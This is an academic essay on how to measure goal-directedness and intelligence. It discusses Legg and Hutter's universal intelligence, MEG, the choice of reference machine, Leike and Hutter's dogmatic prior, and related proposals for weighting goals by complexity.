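Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, base a calculation on the idea that Sutton borrowed from Dennett, that having a goal depends on how an observer can best understand a system. They compare two ways of describing a system. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent has a reward function and usually takes the best action for it, with occasional random errors. If both descriptions start out equally likely, then

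P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent ÷ (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the average probability that all the possible agents give to the observed actions, and M_device is the same average for devices. Both are weighted averages. A device with a description of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, and the observer can weight goals in the same way, so that a long goal starts at a disadvantage.

A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally short. AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive, since it chooses moves without searching ahead, but describing it as a device would require a huge list of numbers, which is far longer than "it wants to win at Go."

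Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. The odds were nearly 100,000 to 1 when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though the minimum was 36, because getting there at all was difficult. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the probability that it was a device was close to 1. After 100 random moves, that probability was 92%, since neither description fitted well. These tests used just four goals with equal weights, so they don't show how well the penalty for complex goals works.

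Orseau and colleagues' method treats errors as random, so with enough evidence it counts any systematic mistake as part of the goal. Suppose Ana never takes her umbrella on Mondays, and it rains on 20 Mondays a year. She makes 20 errors in 365 days if her goal is to have the umbrella exactly when it rains, and none if her goal is to follow her exact habit. The formula for random errors adds log₂ of the number of ways to choose 20 days out of 365, or about 108 bits. Excluding Mondays from the goal instead adds about 17 characters of Python, or 136 bits. After one year, the sensible goal gives a total that is 28 bits shorter. After two years, the errors take 220 bits, and the exact habit gives a total that is 84 bits shorter.

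The method also depends on how it counts the computation needed for planning. An agent's description includes its goal but not the work of finding the best action. If computing time isn't counted for devices either, any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a planner of fixed length, which limits how far the evidence can favour an agent. If computing time is counted for devices, they are at such a disadvantage that everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length ℓ of a goal's description twice, which gives the goal a weight of 2^−2ℓ. That may work, but the result in close cases then depends on a penalty the observer chose.

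### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, exclude trivial goals without charging for complexity. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues U than by guessing at random. The prediction comes from a policy π_β that favours actions with higher expected utility but is otherwise as random as possible, where β sets how strongly it favours them. With n options at each decision,

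MEG = max over β of the expected sum of [ log π_β(action taken) − log(1 ÷ n) ].

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, which is 0.28 bits better than a coin toss. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one decision between two options.

To block trivial goals, the observer chooses which variables the utility function may depend on and leaves out the system's own actions. For example, the mouse can have preferences about the cheese but not about turning left. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if utility may depend on actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. If the observer leaves out a variable the system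 cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

MEG doesn't solve the problem of reversed goals, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for wanting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to anything that does worse than chance would fix this. Like Kosoy's measure, MEG would then rest on the assumption that systems tend to get what they want.

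One of their experiments shows how an inferred goal can differ from the true one. An agent had to cross a windy grid to a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the region, the agent's score for the true goal fell, because more policies did well at it. When they instead searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, so it seemed to want only those squares. An observer would therefore have attributed a narrower goal to it than the one it had.

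MEG also grows with the number of decisions. Someone who copies out the million random digits perfectly makes a million choices among ten keys and scores 3.32 million bits. A Go player who makes 120 moves, with about 250 legal options each time, can score at most about 960 bits. This growth is reasonable if MEG measures how much evidence there is that a system has a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it, but it makes MEG a poor measure of how complex the goal is.

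## Whether complex goals should count for more in a measure of intelligence

An assessor who has a fixed list of goals and knows how complex each one is must still decide how much success at each goal should count toward a single measure of intelligence. In Goertzel's 2002 account, complex goals count for more, because an organism's intelligence grows with the total complexity of the goals it can achieve. Tegmark's phrase "ability to accomplish complex goals" suggests the same. By contrast, Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, gives the most weight to the simplest environments.

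### How universal intelligence works

Legg and Hutter want a measure of intelligence that also works for agents without language, so they specify every agent's goal through rewards, as a trainer does with a dog. The agent's only fixed aim is to collect as much reward as possible from its environment. Winning at Go, for example, becomes an environment that makes the opponent's moves and gives a reward for a win. The goal is then part of the environment, so one complexity score covers both.

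The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The sum includes only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes how the environment behaves. Each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight.

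There are infinitely many computable environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which hardly anyone would call the intelligent answer. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has the same problem, because many possible environments fit what it has seen so far. If simple environments count for more, agents that favor simple explanations get higher scores on average.

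Such a bet can still fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note. A sensible player will be saying "yes" by the thirteenth note, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" to it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure should reward choices that are likely to succeed, given what the agent knows. This is why V is an expected reward, so a lucky guess at a random 40-bit code earns almost no credit.

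The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment can be complex but easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does, as we saw with plans and search. It can also be simple but hard, like a Go opponent that plays perfectly by searching every possible game. The program for that opponent is only slightly longer than the rules, while a program that imitates a particular professional's habits and blind spots would be far longer. Because simpler environments get more weight, the perfect opponent counts for vastly more than the professional, even though it is much harder to beat.

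### The simple learner and Deep Blue

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a very basic learning program. The program keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action that looks best nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It plays chess very badly but can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. If a chess environment takes about 10,000 bits to describe, as the rules of Go do, then perfect play adds at most 2^(−10,000) to Deep Blue's score, so the basic learner has the higher universal intelligence.

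Legg and Hutter consider this the right result for a measure of *general* intelligence. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until someone reprogrammed it.

I think the example supports counting many environments, but not giving simple ones more weight. Equal weights over a large and varied set of environments would probably also put the learner ahead. Goertzel's 2002 account might too, because it adds up the complexity of all the goals an organism can achieve, and the learner can achieve far more of them.

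### Two agents and two environments

A smaller example isolates the effect of the weights. One environment has K = 5 and the other K = 15. Agent A scores 0.6 in the simple environment and 0.9 in the complex one. Agent B scores 0.7 and 0.1. With the weights of universal intelligence,

A: 2⁻⁵ × 0.6 + 2⁻¹⁵ × 0.9 ≈ 0.0188

B: 2⁻⁵ × 0.7 + 2⁻¹⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0219

Other weights reverse the ranking:

| Weight of each environment | Agent A | Agent B |
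|---|---|---|
| 2^(−K) | 0.0188 | 0.0219 |
| Equal | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| In proportion to K | 16.5 | 5.0 |

B wins under the first rule because the simple environment counts 1,024 times as much as the complex one. A's lead in the complex environment is eight times B's lead in the simple one, so the agents would tie if the simple environment counted eight times as much. That would happen if the environments differed in complexity by three bits (less than half a character of Python) instead of ten.

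The weights don't always matter. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, which is Tegmark's test, it ranks higher under any positive weights. Environments where two agents score the same also don't affect their ranking. If A and B both got full scores in the simple environment, their ranking would depend on the complex one, even under universal intelligence. But their simple-environment scores would have to be almost exactly equal, because scoring 0.999 there instead of 1 loses an agent more than it could gain by going from 0 to 1 in the complex environment.

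### Alexander's objection

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that an agent's universal intelligence depends almost entirely on its results in environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

How nearly this is true depends on how the reference machine reads programs. The machine has to know where each program ends. Suppose every program begins by stating the length m of the rest, which takes about 2 log₂ m bits. There are 2ᵐ programs of that length, and their combined weight is

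2ᵐ × 2^(−m − 2 log₂ m) = 1 ÷ m².

If each program produces a different environment, those with m above 100 have about 0.6% of the total weight. If the length is stated more compactly, in about log₂ m + 2 log₂ log₂ m bits, their share is about 10%. An agent could therefore fail in all of these environments and still get at least 90% of the available score.

Legg and Hutter expect an agent with a very high score to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. The calculation shows that the formula doesn't guarantee success in the complex ones, but the prediction is still plausible. There are up to 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and some short programs behave in very intricate ways. An agent that mastered all the environments these programs describe would have to be an exceptional learner, and it would probably also do well in some environments that take longer programs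 to describe.

Alexander proposes to compare agents by an election in which the environments are the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that, with finitely many voters, any voting rule that meets two reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. Some rules meet both conditions without a dictator if there are infinitely many voters. These rules use an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of voters can decide the election.

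This proposal goes too far in the other direction. When the rules don't allow a dictator, a finite set of voters can never be a winning bloc. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given limit, so an agent could lose in every environment of up to a billion bits and still win the election. Nobody can carry out the election either, because mathematicians have proved that nobody can exhibit an ultrafilter of the required kind. Alexander accepts that the method is purely theoretical and uses it to prove general facts, for example that a certain kind of team gets better when its members do.

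Alexander also shows why a measure can't rely on a single demanding goal. In any single deterministic environment, an agent that ignores everything it observes can match a brilliant agent by taking the same actions in the same order.

### Hibbard's objections

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard questions whether Occam's razor applies here. The razor is a rule for preferring short answers, Hibbard argues, but an environment in a test is a question. Longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard kept this point in the shorter version published in 2009, although the paper's reviewers had discouraged it.

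Hibbard acknowledges that if there are infinitely many environments and their total weight is finite, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity increases. They could still rise up to, say, a million bits of complexity before falling. Hibbard prefers to restrict the test to a finite set of environments, arguing that the physical universe contains at most about 10⁹⁰ bits of information. In a finite set, the weights can increase with complexity throughout.

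But for some finite sets of environments, equal weights give every agent the same score. Hibbard proves this for environments that never return to an earlier state, using a version of the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose that the only rewards are 0 and 1, and that all environments with the same number of states count equally. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is another that is identical except that it gives 0. The agent has never been in that state before, so it can't have learned which of the two environments it is in. Its expected reward is therefore one half at every step, whatever it does.

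A useful measure therefore has to favour environments in which the past is a guide to the future. Hibbard acknowledges that this is the reason for giving short programs more weight, since agents can learn a short program's behaviour more easily. I think this is the best defence of Legg and Hutter's weights. It justifies excluding patternless environments, or giving them little weight, but it doesn't justify halving the weight for every bit added to an environment's description, because an environment with a long description, such as chess, can still have plenty of patterns to learn.

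Another objection is that if early rewards count for more than later ones in every environment, even the best agents will score almost nothing in very complex environments, because they need so long to learn. This is less of a problem for the original formula, which lets each environment spread its rewards over time in its own way. Hibbard also points out that a few lucky early actions in simple environments can outweigh good decisions in difficult ones. Some of this luck should cancel out, because an agent that always starts by going left gains in the environment that rewards "left" and loses in the one that rewards "right", and the programs for the two environments are about equally long. If their lengths differ by three bits, though, the environment with the shorter program counts eight times as much as the other.

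Finally, the formula doesn't always favour environments that most people would call simple. Hibbard describes how to build a reference machine on which the one-digit program "1" produces any environment we choose, while every other useful program must begin with a long row of zeros. If we choose chess, it gets half the maximum possible weight, and Deep Blue easily beats the basic learner. To avoid this, Hibbard would measure programs in an ordinary programming language for numerical work and set a minimum and maximum length.

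### Goertzel's explicit weights

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, leaves the weights to the assessor. In the version that Goertzel (2021) gives in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, pragmatic general intelligence is, in essence,

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g), summed over environments μ and goals g.

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal within that environment, and V is the agent's expected performance on the goal. The full formula also specifies the periods over which it makes sense to judge each goal. Unlike universal intelligence, this formula can give separate weights to winning at Go and to facing a professional.

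Goertzel says that this definition, with ν and γ as the gauge of complexity, formally captures "achieving complex goals in complex environments". I don't think it does, because nothing in the formula requires the heavily weighted goals to be complex. If an assessor puts all the weight on switching on a lamp, a device that switches on lamps gets the highest possible score. In the example with two agents, A wins if the simple environment has half the weight, but B wins by 0.64 to 0.63 if it has 90%. The formula usefully makes the assessor's choice of weights visible, but it doesn't help the assessor choose them.

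Goertzel's proposals don't all favour complex goals. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* suggests defining complexity as a rich variety of patterns. But *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) uses the simplicity of goals and environments, judged by how easily agents with bodies could communicate about them. *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Monroe) describes universal intelligence as roughly the average complexity of the utility functions a system can optimise. This reverses the weighting, because the formula for universal intelligence gives less credit for success in complex environments.

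A second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides an agent's results by the computing resources it uses. An agent that scores 0.6 with one unit of resources then beats one that scores 0.9 with ten. Legg and Hutter reject this kind of adjustment. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They think efficiency matters for building AI but isn't part of what intelligence means.

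Goertzel measures breadth separately, by how evenly an agent's success is spread over different situations. An agent that does equally well in eight equally weighted situations has a breadth of 3 bits, and one that succeeds in only one has a breadth of 0. An agent that does equally badly in all eight also gets 3 bits, so breadth is informative only alongside a measure of success.

### Results at each level of difficulty

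An assessor can avoid choosing weights by not adding up the results. Hernández-Orallo, who measures difficulty by the simplest policy that works, favours reporting how well an agent does at each level of difficulty. If difficulty rises with complexity, the report for the two agents above would be 0.6 and 0.9 for A, and 0.7 and 0.1 for B. Readers can see that B is slightly better than A at the simple task and nearly useless at the complex one, which they couldn't learn from either 0.0219 or 0.8.

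To get a single number, one can add up the success rates at each level of difficulty. An agent that always succeeds up to level 12 and always fails after that scores 12. This sum gives each level equal weight, however many tasks it contains, and stays finite as long as success rates fall quickly enough at high levels. METR's time horizon summarises a similar curve of success against difficulty, with difficulty measured by human working time.

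Hernández-Orallo's C-Test shows that tests of this kind are practical. Legg and Hutter describe it as a set of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, graded by a complexity measure that accounts for program length and running time. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. The second sequence continues with g because it alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test only measures prediction, whereas succeeding in the world also requires action.

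### Chollet's measure

The AI researcher François Chollet would give no credit for achieving complex goals as such. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and go through similar experience, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

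The measure accounts for generalisation difficulty, which is roughly the share of a task's solution that the system couldn't have taken from its training. Suppose the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits. The generalisation difficulty is 0.1 if the best solution to the training examples already supplies 900 of those bits, and 0.8 if it supplies only 200. A system earns more credit in the second case, although the solution is equally complex in both. The measure then divides this credit by the system's prior knowledge plus its experience. So a program with the rule for the Tower of Hanoi built in earns less for solving the puzzle than one that learned the rule from the same amount of experience.

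Chollet's measure explains better than Legg and Hutter's weights why Deep Blue seems unintelligent, since its programmers supplied most of what it needed to win. But Chollet's measure also includes a choice of weights, because it applies only to a given scope of tasks, which someone has to choose. It can also rank a fast learner that knows almost nothing above a slow learner that can do almost everything. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

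### Difficulty relative to ability

Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, gives more credit for complex goals, but adjusts it for what the system could already do. Let C be the goal's complexity, the least information needed to achieve it completely. Let Q be the system's expected ability at goals of that kind, and I its actual performance. Then

difficulty = C ÷ Q, and intelligence relative to difficulty = (C ÷ Q) × (I ÷ Q).

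Suppose an amateur and a professional both solve a problem with C = 12, so that I = 1 for each. If the amateur's expected ability is 3 and the professional's is 6, the problem's difficulty is 4 for the amateur and 2 for the professional. The amateur's intelligence score is then 4/3, four times the professional's score of 1/3, even though the amateur has half the ability.

Like a golf handicap, this makes sense as a measure of how impressive a performance was, but it penalises a system for being reliably good, which a measure of intelligence shouldn't do. Hochberg also concedes that Q will be "challenging if not impossible to estimate" for a given agent, and offers a version that uses the average ability of a population instead. This removes the penalty because everyone has the same benchmark, and credit rises in direct proportion to complexity, as in the last row of the table for agents A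 and B. This version is probably the closest of these formulas to Goertzel's and Tegmark's original wording.

### Human abilities instead of goals

Tegmark has since co-written a definition that hardly mentions goals. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and speed, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Goals appear mainly in the description of planning, one of the narrower skills under reasoning.

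Each of the ten abilities counts for 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 0 for storing new long-term memories.

This approach removes the question of how much complex goals should count, but it still requires a choice of weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. If long-term memory storage counted twice as much as each of the other abilities, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 52%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, notes that the psychological theory originated independently but the weights are a later, discretionary choice. It also calls it an open question whether the adapted tests measure the same thing in machines as in people. Legg and Hutter raised a similar worry about IQ tests in 2007.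 A person who does well on them is unlikely to be relying only on tricks for answering IQ questions, but a computer program could be.

### The charge of circularity

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals is circular if complex goals are then defined as the ones that take intelligence to achieve. Legg and Hutter come close to this when they describe the reasoning behind the C-Test. They write that if intelligence is the ability to deal with complexity, the most complex questions are the hardest because they will "by definition" require the most intelligence.

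A definition of strength as the ability to lift heavy things has the same form, but it isn't circular, because we can weigh things on a scale without asking anyone to lift them. A definition of intelligence needs a similar way to measure complexity. The C-Test's designers calculate the complexity of each sequence from the length and running time of a program before anyone tries to continue the sequence, so testing could have shown that people find the "complex" sequences easy. According to Legg and Hutter, the results on people were intuitively reasonable.

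Description length, the smallness of the target and the number of steps sometimes rank goals oddly, but using them to define intelligence isn't circular, because they can be defined without referring to intelligence. Hernández-Orallo's measure of difficulty doesn't refer to intelligence either. Universal intelligence also avoids circularity, because its weights depend only on the lengths of programs. Chollet's generalisation difficulty depends on a task, its solutions and the training material, not on the learner's intelligence.

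Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence avoids circularity only if the assessor has a reason for the weights other than how much intelligence each goal seems to need. Hochberg's first formula has a more serious problem, because we need to know a system's ability before we can calculate how intelligently it performed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels have a similar problem, since they grade a goal by the capabilities an agent needs to pursue it.

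If "complex" means "takes a skilled person a long time", the definition can't explain what makes people intelligent. It can still help us assess machines, because we can time people without relying on any machine's performance. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition also takes human intelligence as given, but it isn't circular, because psychologists can specify the tests without first deciding which machines are intelligent. Item response theory also avoids circularity, even though it estimates ability and difficulty together from the same answers, because the estimates also predict how people will do on questions they haven't yet attempted, and those predictions can be wrong.

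## Whether any criterion can avoid an arbitrary reference point

Every criterion for goal complexity has at least one free choice that can change which of two goals counts as more complex. Free choices would do no harm if they were all like the choice between feet and metres, which changes the measured lengths of tables but not which table is longest.

An assessor who counts steps has to decide what a step is. Typing out the million digits takes far more steps than winning at Go if each keystroke counts as one, but copying them from a computer file takes fewer if "copy" and "paste" each count as one. An assessor who measures human working time has to decide whose time to use. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long over some repairs as the software's own maintainers. At those rates, a repair that takes a maintainer one hour might take a contractor 18, while one that takes a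 maintainer two hours might take a contractor only 10.

Smallness depends on how the assessor divides and weights the outcomes, so a win at Go can score 1 bit or hundreds. Graded judgement depends on how much weight each feature gets. Suppose raters score winning at Go 5 for reasoning and 1 for language, and score interpreting a speech 2 for reasoning and 5 for language. Interpreting the speech is more complex if the two features count equally (7 to 6), but winning at Go is more complex if reasoning counts double (11 to 9).

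For description length, the main choice is the reference machine. Universal intelligence and Hernández-Orallo's measure of difficulty also depend on it. Mathematicians have studied this choice far more closely than the others, and have proved a limit on how much it can matter.

### The invariance theorem

Suppose a program in Python that runs Lisp, another programming language, takes 30,000 bits. Anyone can put this interpreter in front of a Lisp program to get a Python program that does the same thing. The shortest description of a goal in Python is therefore at most 30,000 bits longer than the shortest one in Lisp. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves the general version for two universal machines U and V:

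K_U(g) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(g),

where K_U(V) is the length of the shortest interpreter for V on U. The same argument works with U and V swapped. Together, the two inequalities give the invariance theorem,

|K_U(g) − K_V(g)| ≤ c for every goal g,

where c is the length of the longer interpreter. It depends on the two machines but not on the goal.

The choice of machine matters proportionally less as descriptions get longer. If a goal takes a billion bits to describe, a difference of 30,000 bits is only 0.003%. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists have therefore treated the choice as largely insignificant, and they prove only theorems that are true for every universal machine.

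But the theorem is little help in comparing two particular goals. It guarantees that they keep their order only if their scores differ by more than the combined length of the two interpreters, which is 60,000 bits if each is 30,000 bits long. Of the five example goals, only the list of random digits, at 3.32 million bits, differs from the rest by that much. The other four score 10,000 bits or less, so the theorem doesn't rule out any order among them.

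### A machine with Go built in

Müller illustrates the problem with a machine that prints one particular string of a million random bits when it receives the program "0". A goal can be built into a machine in a similar way. The program "0" could test for a win at Go, while "1" followed by any ordinary program would run that program as usual. This machine is still universal because it can run everything the ordinary machine can.

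| Goal | Ordinary machine | Machine with Go built in |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | 100 bits | 101 bits |
| Open the 40-bit lock in one try | 200 bits | 201 bits |
| Tower of Hanoi, 20 discs | 2,000 bits | 2,001 bits |
| Win at Go | 10,000 bits | 1 bit |
| Type out a million random digits | 3.32 million bits | 3.32 million bits |

Winning at Go is now the simplest of the five goals. The invariance theorem still holds, and its constant is about 10,000 bits because an interpreter for the new machine has to contain the test for a win.

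The same method can produce any ranking. We can assign the programs 0, 10, 110, 1110 and 11110 to the five goals in any order if we add 11111 to the start of every ordinary program. The five goals then score from 1 to 5 bits, and no other goal's score rises by more than 5 bits. For any finite list of goals and any ranking of them, some universal machine gives that ranking. The constant becomes negligible only as descriptions grow without limit, and the lists of goals that people want to compare are finite.

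The effect on universal intelligence is larger, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), changing the machine can multiply an environment's share of the total weight by at most 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the environment's own program and the other from the total. If c is 10 bits, little more than one character of Python, the limit is about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank, but they also write that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

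### The dogmatic prior

Eight years later, Hutter reached the opposite conclusion. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the measure "entirely subjective". They show this using AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had designed. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it has the highest possible universal intelligence if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

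Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes AIXI follow any computable policy, even one as foolish as doing nothing, as long as the policy earns a little reward.

1. Start with the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments.
2. Add an environment that behaves exactly like this mixture while the agent does nothing. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 for ever.
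3. Give the threatening environment 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is still a legitimate choice of weights.
4. While the agent does nothing, both parts predict the same observations. Experience therefore can't change the odds, which stay at 100 to 1.
5. If the agent acts, it expects a reward of 0 with probability 100/101. Even if it would get the maximum reward of 1 otherwise, acting is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099.
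6. If doing nothing is worth more than 0.01, AIXI does nothing.

Leike and Hutter call these weights the dogmatic prior. In another of their examples, an agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets only every third digit right. AIXI sticks to this policy and does worse than random guessing.

A bad choice of reference machine does much less damage to a program that only makes predictions. It adds a limited number of errors, because each wrong prediction is evidence against the assumptions behind it. AIXI, by contrast, never takes the action that would show the threat to be empty. Leike and Hutter point out that other agents that weigh possible environments this way have the same weakness. Extra exploration can help, but the agent may have to try actions that it expects to turn out very badly.

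Three results about universal intelligence follow:

- If the measure stays fixed, some choice of machine for AIXI brings its score as close as we like to the lowest that any agent can get.
- If AIXI stays fixed, some choice of machine for the measure gives AIXI a score near 0 while other agents score near 1. It is enough to put nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes AIXI's first action for ever and rewards any other first action for ever.
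- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some choice of machine brings its score as close as we like to the highest that any agent can get.

The rigged machine doesn't have to be very different from the ordinary one. In the example above, where the threshold ε is 0.01, Leike and Hutter calculate that running the ordinary machine on the rigged one takes ⌈−log₂ ε⌉ = 7 extra bits, which is less than one character of Python.

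They also construct a machine that gives every policy the same score when only the agent's first m steps count. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions at each step. Every program on this machine begins with m extra bits, one per step, and the machine swaps the two actions whenever that step's bit is 1. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so on average neither action is better than the other, and a policy of doing nothing scores as high as AIXI.

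Tegmark's test needs no weights, because it ranks one program above another only if the first does at least as well at every goal and better at one or more. But Leike and Hutter prove that no policy beats another on this test when it covers all computable environments. If two policies ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads to that situation and then rewards only the first policy's choice, and another rewards only the second's. The test can still rank programs on a limited list of goals, but someone has to choose the list.

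### The search for a natural machine

Few people would choose the dogmatic machine by accident, and Leike and Hutter themselves consider it unnatural. If mathematicians could define "natural", they could exclude such machines.

One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and the ordinary machine can each simulate the other using a short interpreter. Limiting each interpreter to 5,000 bits would exclude the machine with Go built in. It might not exclude the dogmatic machine for "do nothing", because an interpreter for that machine needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold, which can all be short. Leike and Hutter also object that the proposal still requires choosing the machine that the others must be close to. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of states and symbols a machine may have. That would exclude machines with complicated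 goals built in, but someone would still have to choose among the remaining small machines.

Müller tried to derive naturalness from how easily machines imitate one another. The machine with Go built in needs 1 bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about 10,000 bits to imitate it. After a universal machine reads a bit of input, it behaves like some other machine, so feeding it random bits produces a random walk from machine to machine. Müller hoped that in the long run the walk would spend a fixed share of its time at each universal machine, and only a tiny share at each contrived one. These shares, called a stationary distribution, could serve as weights for averaging over all machines.

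Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof constructs an endless series of universal machines. From the first machine, the walk moves on to the second with probability 1/2, then from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The chance that it follows the series for ever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29.

The walk can therefore leave any starting machine and never return, and in the long run every machine's share is zero.

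Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but Müller shows that no such set can be uniquely natural, because systematically renaming everything the machines print gives another set that works equally well. Müller compares this to describing a box of gas by listing the particles' positions before their velocities or after them. For goals, renaming can matter a great deal. For example, if the record of a Go game begins with the result, a test for a win only has to read the first symbol. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail because of this ambiguity.

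Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, are more hopeful. They show that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing how to encode the machines it simulates, and they think it is easier to defend an encoding as natural than to defend a machine as natural. Müller's argument suggests that people would also have to agree on how to encode outcomes.

Averaging over many machines makes any single one less important. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) does this with many small machines listed in order of size, and acknowledges that the order of the list is still arbitrary. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, averages over all universal machines and proves that the result is always equivalent to using some single universal machine. The arbitrary choice is then how to weight the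 machines. For prediction, Young shows that the starting weights matter less as data accumulates, but someone scoring a goal has no comparable stream of data to correct a bad choice.

Some evidence suggests that uncontrived machines tend to agree. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (2017) reports that quite different models of computation produce similar outputs with similar frequencies. An earlier paper, *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008), proposes calling a model of computation natural if it closely preserves the order that such models share. People could then test by experiment whether a machine is natural. But the definition depends on what most machines do, and agreement on short strings doesn't guarantee agreement on goals that take thousands of bits to describe.

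### Legg and Veness's test

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) chose a simple machine and checked whether the results made sense, rather than looking for the right machine. Their machine runs BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, to which they added a ninth that writes a random symbol. They generated programs at random, with short ones more likely, and used each as an environment. An agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is its average reward across these environments.

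Rewards ranged from −100 to 100. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test.

With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness had expected, from lowest to highest:

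1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which usually repeats the action that has paid best on average and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), which learns the value of each action after each observation.
4. Q(λ), a more general form of the same method.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts how fast it learns.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI that builds a model of its environment and simulates possible futures.

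MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials, but the others kept their order. The results were also much the same when Legg and Veness used 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, or swapped the order in which programs gave observations and rewards.

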